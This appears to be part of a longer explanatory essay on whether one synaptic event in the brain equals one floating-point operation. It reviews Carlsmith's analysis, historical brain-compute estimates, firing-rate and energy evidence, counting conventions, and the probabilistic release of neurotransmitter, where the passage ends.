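# Is a synaptic transmission equivalent to one floating-point operation?

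## The two units, and what it could mean to equate them

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. They signal to one another mainly at synapses, the junctions where an output fibre of one neuron meets the surface of the next. Engineers rate computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a count of arithmetic steps. Comparing brains with computers requires a way to convert synaptic activity into FLOP/s. The usual method is a crude one in which we count the spikes (nerve impulses) that arrive at all the brain's synapses in a second and treat each arrival as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

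A synaptic event here means the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and the FLOPs per event is the number of FLOPs assigned to it. If the brain has 1e14 (100 trillion) synapses and each receives one spike per second, it handles 1e14 events per second. At one FLOP per event, its computing power is 1e14 FLOP/s, about the same as one V100, a graphics chip Nvidia released in 2017. The brain would equal a hundred of those chips at 100 FLOPs per event, or a hundredth of one chip at 0.01 FLOPs per event.

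People use answers to this question in forecasts about AI and in other estimates of computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems might perform the tasks that people do. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, converts projected chip capacity into numbers of AI individuals, which requires an assumption about how much computation each individual needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures the computing of whole civilisations in brain-equivalents. It follows reviews that count synaptic events as FLOPs, uses a figure of 1e16 FLOP/s, and acknowledges that the underlying question "has no canonical answer". AI Impacts, a research group that collects such estimates, lists published figures from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, which supports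 that point.

Some of that spread reflects disagreement about biology, but much of it comes from people answering different questions as if they were the same one. Measuring a synapse can't settle which question someone meant to ask.

### One spike, from axon to dendrite

A typical neuron has a cell body (the soma), a tree of branches called dendrites that receive most of its input, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries its output. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane of about −70 millivolts at rest. If the voltage at the soma rises to a threshold near −55 millivolts, voltage-sensitive channels open and ions flow in, causing a spike, a sharp rise in voltage that lasts about a millisecond.

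The spike travels down the axon and into the terminals at the ends of its branches. There it opens more voltage-sensitive channels, and calcium flows in. The calcium can cause vesicles, small sacs full of neurotransmitter, to merge with the membrane and empty into the synaptic cleft, the thin gap between the two cells. Neuroscientists call this release. At many synapses, most arriving spikes cause no release.

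When release does happen, the neurotransmitter drifts across the cleft and binds to receptors on the dendrite of the receiving neuron. The receptors open ion channels, either directly or through a chain of chemical steps, which changes the voltage in that stretch of dendrite. An excitatory synapse moves the voltage towards the firing threshold, and an inhibitory one moves it away. Modellers usually represent the average size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight.

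The change in voltage then spreads towards the soma and combines with changes from other synapses. In the simplest model the changes add up, so the soma's voltage equals its resting value plus the sum of the weights, *w*, of all the synapses where a spike has just arrived. The neuron fires when this voltage crosses the threshold, and the sequence starts again in the next cell.

Carlsmith divides this chain into synaptic transmission, which turns an arriving spike into an effect on the receiving neuron, and the firing decision, which turns those effects into a spike or no spike. The one-FLOP rule assigns one FLOP to each transmission and treats the firing decision as negligible because a neuron has a thousand or more synapses but only one soma. The rule also leaves out the direct electrical junctions between some neurons, the chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and alter many cells together,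 and the glia, the brain's other cells.

The event being counted is the arrival of a spike, but the FLOP is meant to cover computing the spike's effects, and people differ on which effects to include. One modeller includes only the instantaneous jump in voltage. Another follows the slow rise and decay of the current over the next tens of milliseconds, and a third includes whatever the dendrite does with the signal before it reaches the soma.

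### One FLOP, and one multiply-accumulate

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. Computers use base 2 and divide the bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the range, and a fraction that sets the precision. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

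| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Step from 1 to the next larger value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (single precision) | 1, 8, 23 | about 0.0000001 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 1, 5, 10 | about 0.001 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 1, 8, 7 | about 0.008 |
| 8-bit (one common layout) | 1, 4, 3 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit (one common layout) | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 |

The 4-bit format in the last row can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Multiplying two such numbers still counts as a FLOP. A chip that supports several formats does many more operations per second and per joule in the shorter ones, so its FLOP/s rating means little unless the format is given. Many AI chips also work in 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which are not floating-point numbers, so their makers call these calculations simply "operations". Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, since most estimates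 of the precision of synaptic weights are lower than that.

Artificial neural networks spend most of their time multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products to a running total. People normally count each multiply-accumulate, or MAC, as two FLOPs. A spike is all or nothing, so the input can only be 0 or 1 and there is nothing to multiply. That is why Carlsmith takes one addition, and hence one FLOP, as the simple model of a synaptic event. *Brain-Inspired User Positioning for mmWave Beam Management* (2026) makes the same point about artificial networks that communicate in spikes, where an event-driven implementation can just add the weight when a spike arrives.

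Even so, engineers have not agreed on how to count FLOPs. Suppose a thousand spikes reach a neuron. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) counts one multiplication for each non-zero term of a sum and one fewer addition than there are terms, which gives 1,999 FLOPs. *Brain-Inspired User Positioning for mmWave Beam Management* counts either an addition or a whole MAC as one FLOP, which gives 1,000. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead counts FLOPs for each spike the neuron sends out, at one fewer than its number of synapses, so a neuron with a thousand synapses counts as 999 FLOPs each time it fires. If the neuron fires as often as its inputs do, the yearly total is almost the same as under the usual count of one FLOP per transmission.

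These conventions change the total by a factor of two, far less than the disputes over biology do. They matter more when converting FLOPs into energy. *SU-YOLO* (2025), a paper on detecting underwater objects with a spiking network, uses figures for an older generation of chips in which a MAC takes 4.6 picojoules, about five times the 0.9 picojoules for an addition.

A FLOP is also made up of many smaller logical steps. By the figure Carlsmith uses, an 8-bit multiplication in an ordinary digital circuit erases about 500 bits. The exchange rate between a synaptic transmission and a FLOP therefore relates a series of chemical steps that ends in a voltage to a series of switching steps that ends in a number.

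### Four questions under one name

Someone who asks whether an event is "equivalent" to a FLOP may want to know how many FLOPs a computer needs to reproduce what the synapse physically does, to a stated accuracy. The number depends mostly on that accuracy. Carlsmith reports 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating a whole brain at different levels of detail. They range from 1e15 FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to 1e43 FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Dividing by 1e14 events per second gives between 10 and 1e29 FLOPs per event. The range reflects how much of the synapse's behaviour is simulated, not disagreement about what a synapse does.

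The number of operations needed to simulate a system is a poor guide to the system's own computing power. To simulate a hurricane, for example, a forecaster divides the air into a grid of boxes and calculates the wind, pressure and moisture in each box over a series of short time steps. Halving the width of the boxes in every direction gives eight times as many boxes, and the time step usually has to halve too, so the simulation needs about sixteen times as many operations. The forecaster can keep refining the grid as long as there is money for more computing. But the hurricane computes nothing useful, and it would be odd to say that its computing power increases when the grid gets finer.

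Unlike a hurricane, a brain produces useful results through some of its activity. We can therefore also estimate its replacement compute, the FLOPs needed to do the same task equally well by any method. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* gives an example in which the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes a million-point image ten times a second, and a computer would need 1e8 FLOPs per image. Replacing the retina would then take 1e9 FLOP/s. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so replacing all of it would take about 1e14 FLOP/s.

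That is exactly the total that one FLOP per event gives with the round figures above, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either estimate. The two calculations have almost nothing in common. The retina estimate doesn't count synapses or spikes. It rests on a guess about image processing and on the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina.

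Other authors have meant information content, the number of bits that an event passes on or that a synapse stores. Converting bits to FLOPs requires a further assumption, which can affect the result more than anything else does. In one of the older estimates that Carlsmith collects, Robert Freitas (1996) counted each event as one bit and divided the total by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the day worked on 64-bit numbers. In another, Bostrom (1998) gave each signal five bits and counted every bit as an operation. An event is therefore worth 1/64 of a FLOP by Freitas's method and five operations by Bostrom's. Of this 320-fold difference, a factor of 5 comes from assumptions about the brain and a factor of 64 from the way bits are converted to operations.

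The timing of a spike can also carry information. If a neuron fires about once a second and the receiving cell can detect the spike's timing to within a millisecond, the spike picks out one of a thousand possible moments, or about ten bits. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, gave Carlsmith the same rough figure per spike. A synapse might therefore transmit more bits than its weight contains, or far fewer if release fails most of the time.

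We can also ask how many synaptic events the brain uses to perform one FLOP. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper requires 49 single-digit products and a good deal of carrying, which might take a person five minutes. At 1e14 synaptic events per second, the brain handles 3e16 events in that time to complete one FLOP, with some risk of error. By this measure, one synaptic event equals about 3e-17 FLOP.

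No one proposes that as the brain's computing power, because most of those events served other purposes, such as seeing the page, holding the pencil and staying upright. The rest ran a clumsy procedure learned at school on machinery that evolved for something else. Copying a brain synapse by synapse may be as unfair a test of a computer as doing sums is of a brain, since the computer could perhaps do the brain's work some other way with far less computation.

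These differences can change whether the brain or AI hardware appears more energy-efficient. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) first treats each synaptic event as one operation, which puts the brain at between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips surveyed fell below even the lower figure. The paper then compares energy use per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain, or 6 joules a word, and language models running on standard data-centre chips used distinctly less. Olin-Ammentorp calls equating a synapse's noisy chemistry with a multiplication "undoubtedly reductive", and the per-word comparison attributes all the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain is doing other things at the same time.

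### Bricks, steel, and how much is enough

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what an estimate from the brain can and cannot establish. Someone wants to build a bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. There is already one bridge. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough. The minimum could be much smaller, because the old bridge is only one example and its builders may have wasted bricks.

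Now suppose the old bridge is steel. We can still ask how many bricks it would take to do what the steel does, but the question of how many bricks the bridge is *equivalent* to has no answer until we specify what we want to know. Likewise, a brain does not run on FLOPs, and the number of FLOPs it is equivalent to depends on what we want to preserve.

Carlsmith sorts the quantities people might want into four groups. The broadest is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do all the brain's tasks by any method. This is the closest to what he wants to know but the hardest to estimate, because the brain is a single working example and gives only indirect evidence about the fewest FLOP/s a design could need.

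One can narrow the options by requiring the computer to work in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like it must be. He illustrates this with the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. Playing the game "the way the 6502 does it" could mean copying each transistor, each logic gate, or only the overall layout of the chip. The chip can be correctly described at any of these levels, and each description gives a different number of FLOPs.

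A third group uses the FLOP/s of a system that people could actually find, such as the first one that human engineers will build. This figure is the most useful for predicting when machines will match people, but it depends on much besides neuroscience. The remaining group consists of direct analogies with computers, such as "how many operations per second does the brain perform?" Most of these reduce to one of the other groups, because the number of operations depends on what one counts. For example, ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses.

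He also proposes a test, which is that any such concept should give the right number when applied to a computer whose FLOP/s are known. Measuring a computer by the FLOP/s needed to simulate it fails this test badly if the simulation goes down to the hardware. A V100 has about 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion clock cycles a second. Spending a single FLOP on each transistor in each cycle would take roughly 3e19 FLOP/s, which is 300,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s the chip performs. A neuroscientist who estimates the brain's computing power by simulating every ion channel may be making the same mistake, and has no known FLOP/s figure for the brain to check the estimate against.

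Much of the argument about synapses overlooks the distinction between enough and required. Building a model that uses one FLOP per event and does what a brain does would show that one FLOP per event is enough. Showing that one FLOP is required would mean ruling out every method that uses fewer, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith, who notes this asymmetry, thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 1e21 being required. Spread over 1e14 events per second, those totals come to 10 and 10 million FLOPs per event, though they also have to cover firing decisions, learning and everything else.

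Christiano suggested one reason the two might be closer together. He expected that the brain probably does some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it remains a conjecture.

### Can something that cannot be programmed perform FLOPs?

Some critics reject any conversion between synaptic transmissions and FLOPs. A chip rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply any million pairs of numbers that its format can hold in one second, and a different million pairs in the next. A synapse lacks this flexibility because one of its two numbers, the weight, stays fixed or changes slowly, and the other can only be a spike or no spike. The result goes to one place on one dendrite, and it resembles addition only within a certain range of voltages. On this view, saying that the brain performs 1e14 FLOP/s because 1e14 events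 take place in it per second is like crediting a jar of gas with the FLOPs needed to track its molecules.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes a milder version of this point. It rates the brain by how many connections in its network carry a signal each second, and notes that a computer with a given score can represent many different networks, "whereas we at least do not know how to use the brain so flexibly".

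Defenders of the count can reasonably reply that inflexible operations still do work, and that this work can be measured. Engineers who know in advance which neural network a chip will run can wire the weights into the circuit. The chip then multiplies and adds exactly as a programmable one would and uses less energy, but it can do nothing else. It is still computing, and its work can be measured by how much computation a programmable chip would need to give the same outputs. Synapses are also less fixed than wires in silicon, because they grow, shrink and disappear with experience. The essay *Brain Efficiency* takes this engineering view. It measures energy efficiency in operations per joule and treats how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks as a separate question.

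The reply shows that an event can be equated to a number of FLOPs, but not, as its defenders sometimes want, that the brain has a rating comparable to the one on a chip's data sheet. That rating is a maximum that real programs seldom reach, whereas the event count is based on average firing rates. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, so a maximum for the brain, if that meant anything, would be much higher than 1e14. The wired chip example also doesn't answer the critics' further point that, even if each operation equals a definite number of FLOPs, the task may not have needed all those operations.

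Carlsmith sketches a measure that would answer the objection. It is the fewest FLOP/s that would suffice for the most demanding useful task a device could perform if an ideally skilled programmer programmed it. For a V100 the answer is about 1e14, as it should be. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. Programming might mean teaching a person through speech and reading for as long as one likes, or it might mean setting the brain's weights directly, within limits that keep the brain from becoming a different device. He thinks such limits could be stated but did not try to state them. Until someone does, the brain's 1e14 and the chip's 1e14 are different kinds of number, and a claim that one "equals" the other has to be based on a task or a simulation.

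### What each kind of evidence can settle

Most of what neuroscientists have measured at synapses bears on one of these meanings and provides almost no evidence about the others. For example, a spike that fails to trigger release passes on almost no information, so frequent failures lower the information content of the average event. They don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate it, because a faithful model still has to draw a random number for each spike to determine whether release occurs.

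Measurements of how precisely synapses set their weights also concern information content. They help in choosing a number format, since there is no reason to use 32-bit arithmetic for a weight with only a few dozen distinguishable levels. They cannot determine the number of operations, because a low-precision number can be used in a long calculation.

The slow currents that follow release, the nonlinear behaviour of dendrites and the computer models that reproduce a neuron's output spike by spike are all evidence about simulation cost. They can show that a model using little computation misses something real. Replacement cost depends on whether that omission affects what the animal can do, which recordings from single cells rarely show. Learning adds to both costs. Simulating the machinery that adjusts a weight takes computation, and a substitute that never learned would not do the brain's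 job equally well, so it would need some such machinery of its own.

The most direct evidence about replacement cost comes from artificial systems that perform the same task as some part of the brain. Dividing the FLOPs such a system uses by the number of synaptic events in that part gives an average over millions of synapses doing many things at once, and the result depends on how good the engineers were. It can be well below one FLOP per synaptic event even if simulating each synapse individually would take hundreds of FLOPs.

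## How the one-for-one count is made

Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from its parts and multiply three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × mean firing rate × FLOPs per event

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends out per second, in hertz (Hz). The round figures used so far are 1e11 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 1 Hz. Multiplied together, they give 1e14 events per second, or 1,000 per second for each neuron. At one FLOP per event, that is 1e14 FLOP/s, which we can call the standard count.

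The first two numbers describe the brain, and better measurements could in principle settle them. The third is a decision about how many floating-point operations to count for each synaptic transmission. Published estimates with very different totals often use the same third number and differ only in the first two.

### Counting the synapses

The number of neurons is fairly well known, and Carlsmith cites a 2009 count of about 86 billion, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, show up only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates he found fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, and between 1e14 and 1e15 for the whole brain.

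The standard count uses the bottom of that range, which is probably too low. AI Impacts uses 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre of human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. With a volume of about 475,000 cubic millimetres, the neocortex alone would contain 3.3e14 synapses.

AI Impacts points out that multiplying the average firing rate by the average number of synapses can also give the wrong total if the neurons that fire fastest have more synapses than the others, or fewer. Suppose one neuron fires 1.9 times a second and sends its spikes to 1,900 synapses, while another fires 0.1 times a second and sends them to 100. Their averages are 1 Hz and 1,000 synapses, so the formula predicts 2,000 events per second for the two neurons, but the true number is 3,620. Nobody seems to have worked out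 how large this error is for a real brain, though a factor of two would matter little compared with the other uncertainties.

### How often neurons fire

In slices of human cortex, one type of neuron averaged up to 338 spikes a second. Recordings from living animals usually show much lower rates, between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10.

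Even those recordings may overstate the average firing rate. Experimenters find neurons by detecting their spikes with an electrode, so they easily miss cells that stay quiet. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense. If the recorded cells are the active tenth and fire at 5 Hz, the average over all the cells is about 0.5 Hz.

Lennie avoided the problem by asking how many spikes the cortex has enough energy to produce. Cells carry energy in molecules of ATP, and he estimated that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion of them. About half of that use is due to the currents the spike sets off at receiving synapses, and a third is due to sending the spike along the axon. Nearly all of the molecules, 2.2 billion, power the pumps that move ions back across the membrane.

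He then calculated how much energy the cortex has available for spikes. Its glucose consumption yields about 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute, and the ion pumps use half, 1.7e21. Keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltage takes 1.3e21, which leaves 3.9e20 for spikes. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for each to fire 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

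The result depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy, for instance, the cortex could sustain about a third more spikes. Lennie also scaled up many of his figures from rat neurons. He therefore tried a set of fairly extreme assumptions that all either lowered the energy needed per spike or raised the energy available, and got 0.94 Hz. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

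This is strong evidence against an average of 100 Hz, which many older estimates assumed. A cortex running at that rate would need 79 times its normal energy. Neurons reach 100 Hz for short periods when an animal is doing a task, but few can do so at once. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal and found that only one cortical neuron in 312 could be sending one at any moment, even if the rest stayed silent. An average of 10 Hz is harder to exclude for the whole brain, because the energy budget covers only the neocortex. Some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are much more active.

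AI Impacts estimated an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith, who gave most weight to the energy evidence, used 0.1 to 1 Hz. Multiplying 0.1 Hz by 1e14 synapses gives 1e13 synaptic transmissions per second, and multiplying 1 Hz by 1e15 synapses gives 1e15. If the average rate were actually 10 Hz, the top of the range would rise to 1e16.

The two ends of this range are less likely than they look, because the number of synapses and the firing rate are not independent. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike, so its energy supply supports fewer spikes. Lennie's own figures, 3.3e14 synapses at 0.16 Hz, give about 5e13 events per second in the cortex, and his generous assumptions raise that to 3e14. The rest of the brain would add to this total. The standard count of 1e14 is therefore reasonable, although it is probably based on too few synapses and too high a firing rate.

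### How a synapse operation became a FLOP

People counted synaptic events long before they settled on FLOPs as the unit. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 1e16 "synapse operations" a second. He used this unit because he thought the usual ratings for computers, instructions or FLOPs per second, didn't quite suit a brain.

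Merkle also checked the count against the brain's energy use. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. He calculated that each jump uses about 5e-15 joules, so 10 watts could power at most 2e15 jumps a second. He converted jumps to synaptic operations by reasoning that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is time for about 100 synapses in a row along a path of roughly 100 millimetres, or one synapse per jump. The resulting limit of 2e15 synaptic operations a second is a fifth of his direct count. It is still much higher than Lennie's energy budget would allow, partly because Merkle allotted 10 of the brain's 25 watts to signalling, whereas Lennie found that spikes use only about 13% of the cortex's energy.

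Merkle made a separate estimate from the retina, in what he called analog adds. He described these as "intuitively more powerful" than synapse operations, so he did not treat the two as equal.

Mead (1990), in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, called each synaptic event a "complex operation". He put the total at 1e16 a second, although his figures of 1e16 synapses and ten pulses a second reaching each one would give 1e17. Mead, an engineer who designed chips modelled on nervous tissue, wanted to compare how much energy brains and computers use. Stanford University's *Our Technology* describes his comparison as one computer instruction against one synaptic activation.

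But in the same paper, Mead suggested that a single transistor does something "loosely comparable" to what a synapse does, and that a few transistors wired together could imitate a synapse very well. A digital computer of the time switched about 10,000 transistors for each operation. By that comparison, a synaptic event would equal less than a thousandth of an operation.

Later estimates used the same multiplication with different numbers. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2e16 calculations a second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 100 signals a second at each of 5e14 synapses and counted five operations per signal. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark did the calculation explicitly in FLOPs, multiplying 1e11 neurons by 1e4 connections each and one firing a second. He said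 this might suggest that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to simulate a brain, but warned of many poorly understood complications.

The last column below replaces each author's count of events with the standard 1e14 per second but keeps the author's value for an event.

| Estimate | Synapses | Rate per second | Value of one event | Published total per second | Total at the standard count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
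| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 1e16 | 1e14 |
| Mead | 1e16 | 10 | 1 complex operation | 1e16 | 1e14 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2e16 | 1e14 |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 5 operations | 1e17 | 5e14 |
| *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* | 1e12 | 100 | 10 FLOPs | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 1e15 | 1e14 |

Given the same count of events, four of the six estimates reach the same figure and differ only in the name of the unit. The other two differ because they count each event as five or ten operations. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* assumes only 1e9 neurons, about a hundredth of the real number, but a firing rate a hundred times the standard one. These errors cancel, so it still arrives at 1e14 events per second.

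Carlsmith points out that the wider set of estimates he reviewed vary mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. They all share one basic method, so if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Their agreement on how many operations to count per synaptic event is weak evidence for that figure, because few of these authors argued for it at length.

Other differences between estimates come from how many calculations each event is assumed to need. Kurzweil (2005), in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that reproducing what the brain's regions do takes 1e16 calculations per second. He estimates 1e19 for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, assuming 1,000 calculations per event.

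AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reaches a high value by an unusual method. It treats synaptic events as messages passed along a network, then divides supercomputers' FLOP/s by the number of messages they can pass per second. This gives about 500 FLOPs per event and a total of 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s for the brain. But the ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against communication in a few large machines. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar balance, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

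### The case for one FLOP, and for two

The argument for exactly one FLOP leaves learning aside, so that a synapse's weight *w* stays fixed, and assumes that an arriving spike's only relevant effect is to shift the receiving neuron's voltage by *w*. A program that keeps the voltage as a running total *V* then needs only one addition per spike, replacing *V* with *V* + *w*. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested this model to Carlsmith.

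Because a spike is all or nothing, a program can add the synapse's weight without first multiplying it by the spike, though some authors count that multiplication as a second FLOP. The case for two FLOPs is better in artificial neural networks, whose units pass on graded numbers that people often compare to firing rates. A rate of 7 differs from a rate of 3, so the receiving unit has to multiply the rate by the weight and then add the result.

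Carlsmith replies that a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If it sends ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate-based model can handle them all with one multiplication and one addition. That is two FLOPs for ten spikes, or 0.2 FLOPs per spike, so the comparison with artificial networks may suggest a value below one FLOP per spike.

The reply works well for busy neurons but less well for the average one. At 1 Hz, a typical synapse receives no spikes in most 200-millisecond intervals. A model that updated every synapse five times a second would use ten FLOPs for each spike that arrived, more than it would take to add up the spikes one at a time. To get below one FLOP per event, a rate-based model has to skip the silent neurons or let one artificial unit represent a group of real ones. This also works only if the exact timing of spikes doesn't matter much. Carlsmith guesses that firing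 rates are enough in many contexts but not all, and neuroscientists still disagree about this.

The simple model could also be wrong at its first step, if a spike does more than cause a fixed jump in voltage. Counting spikes can't settle that, because it depends on what synapses and dendrites do.

### Charging by the event or by the clock

The formula counts computation only when a spike arrives, which we can call event-driven counting. Many brain simulations instead advance a clock in small steps and update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 1-millisecond steps, each synapse is updated 1,000 times per second. At one FLOP per update, 1e14 synapses need 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the standard count.

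Counting by time step gives a total of 1e17 whether the average neuron fires at 0.1 Hz or 100 Hz, because the number of steps per second is the same. Dividing that total by the number of events gives 1,000 FLOPs per event at 1 Hz and over 6,000 at Lennie's 0.16 Hz, although the program does only one addition per synapse at each step. Shortening the step to a tenth of a millisecond would multiply both the total and the FLOPs per event by ten.

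This helps to explain some of the high rates in older estimates. In a note, Bostrom treats his 100 Hz both as an average firing rate and as the step rate of a simulation with 10-millisecond steps, and says that 1-millisecond steps would add an order of magnitude. These are different quantities, since 100 Hz is far too high for an average firing rate but quite coarse for a simulation. Kurzweil similarly derived his 200 calculations a second from the 5 milliseconds a connection needs to reset. That is a connection's maximum rate, and most connections are idle nearly all the time.

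Event-driven counting seems better for estimating how much computation is needed. A synapse needs no computation when its weight stays the same and no spike arrives. Ordinary AI chips often multiply by zero, though some newer designs try to avoid it. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem that doesn't affect how much computation the brain's tasks require. He adds that compute budgets could rise by a few orders of magnitude if he is wrong.

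A FLOP count leaves out the extra work of skipping idle synapses. The program has to keep track of which synapses each spike reaches and fetch their weights from scattered places in memory, which can take far longer than adding them. A chip may finish sooner by processing every synapse in order, including the idle ones. Two programs with the same FLOP count can therefore need very different machines.

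A compromise is to update neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrives, as an IBM team did in a large cortical simulation in 2009. With 1e11 neurons and 1-millisecond steps, there are 1e14 neuron updates a second, the same as the number of synaptic events in the standard count. Each update takes several FLOPs even in simple models, so the usual assumption that firing decisions are negligible is wrong here.

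### One to a hundred

Carlsmith's estimates for synaptic transmission range from one FLOP per event to 100. Multiplying these by 1e13 to 1e15 events per second gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale, the number of events and the FLOPs assigned to each event contribute equally to that range.

Carlsmith chose 100 to cover the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's current changes over time, and to leave some room for anything else he might have missed. Critics have called this upper figure poorly justified because it relies mostly on one expert and the rest is padding. They have a point, since Carlsmith says he is not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise these currents with little computation or leave them out. The remaining 60 FLOPs don't correspond to any particular process.

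The padding has little effect on a central estimate, since the logarithmic midpoint of 1 and 100 is 10 and that of 1 and 40 is about 6. Rejecting Sarpeshkar's estimate as well would leave only the single addition and lower the total from 1e15 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The figure of 100 is not a true upper limit, because someone who thinks synapses need updating every millisecond would estimate far more.

Forecasters have used these figures more confidently than Carlsmith did. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, built on them in her 2020 forecasts of when AI would transform the economy. Such forecasts also need an estimate of the computation used to train a system, which involves running it many times. Open Philanthropy gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from about 5 million games. If the assumed size of the system comes from a brain estimate, counting ten times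 as many FLOPs per event means each run takes ten times as much computation.

The figures are still in use. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, supposes that matching one neural event might take a thousand transistor operations. By Mead's old figure, that is only a tenth of one computer operation, though it sounds generous. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1e16 FLOP/s for a brain, which is 100 FLOPs per event at the standard count.

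Shiller first suggests counting one FLOP each time a neuron or connection "could fire". Taken literally, this is closer to counting time steps than counting events. He then adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s as the benchmark for a human brain, although he thinks current AI models are a more sensible guide to what digital minds will need. In his moderate scenario for 2050, digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing power, enough to run about 3 million of them at once at that benchmark. The number would be about 30 million at one FLOP per event and about 300,000 at 100 FLOPs per event.

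## Unreliable release: how many arriving spikes have any effect

The argument for one FLOP per event assumes that every arriving spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, *w*. At many synapses that is true only on average. If a synapse releases neurotransmitter for one spike in four, the spike that triggers release has four times the average effect and the other three have none. If all synapses did this, the 1e14 events per second in the standard count would cause only 2.5e13 releases, which raises the question of why the other 7.5e13 events should count as computation.

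A spike can fail to release any transmitter because the calcium that flows into the terminal has to reach sensor proteins on a vesicle that is already docked, or held against the membrane ready to merge with it. A terminal may have only one or two docked vesicles, and the calcium near them soon disperses, so whether a given vesicle merges is a matter of chance. The odds depend partly on the sensor. *Synapses in the cerebral cortex are more reliable* (idw, 2025), a press release from Leipzig University, describes recordings from mouse tissue in which the sensor at cortical synapses responded to much lower calcium concentrations than a related protein in the rear part of the brain. The researchers think this helps make cortical synapses more reliable.

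### Release as a series of coin tosses

The usual model treats release like tossing several coins at once. Suppose a synapse has *N* release sites, each with one docked vesicle. When a spike arrives, each site releases its vesicle with probability *r*, independently of the others, and every vesicle has the same effect, *a*, on the receiving cell. The number of vesicles released then follows a binomial distribution, which gives:

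mean effect = *N* × *r* × *a*

chance of no release = (1 − *r*)^*N*

The mean effect is the synaptic weight. A synapse's release probability, *p*, is the chance that at least one of its sites releases. If it has *N* sites and each releases with probability *r*, *p* is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. With one site, *p* equals *r*, but with six sites that each release a third of the time, *p* is 0.91. A published release probability is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it describes a site, a synapse or a connection, which is all the synapses that one neuron makes on another.

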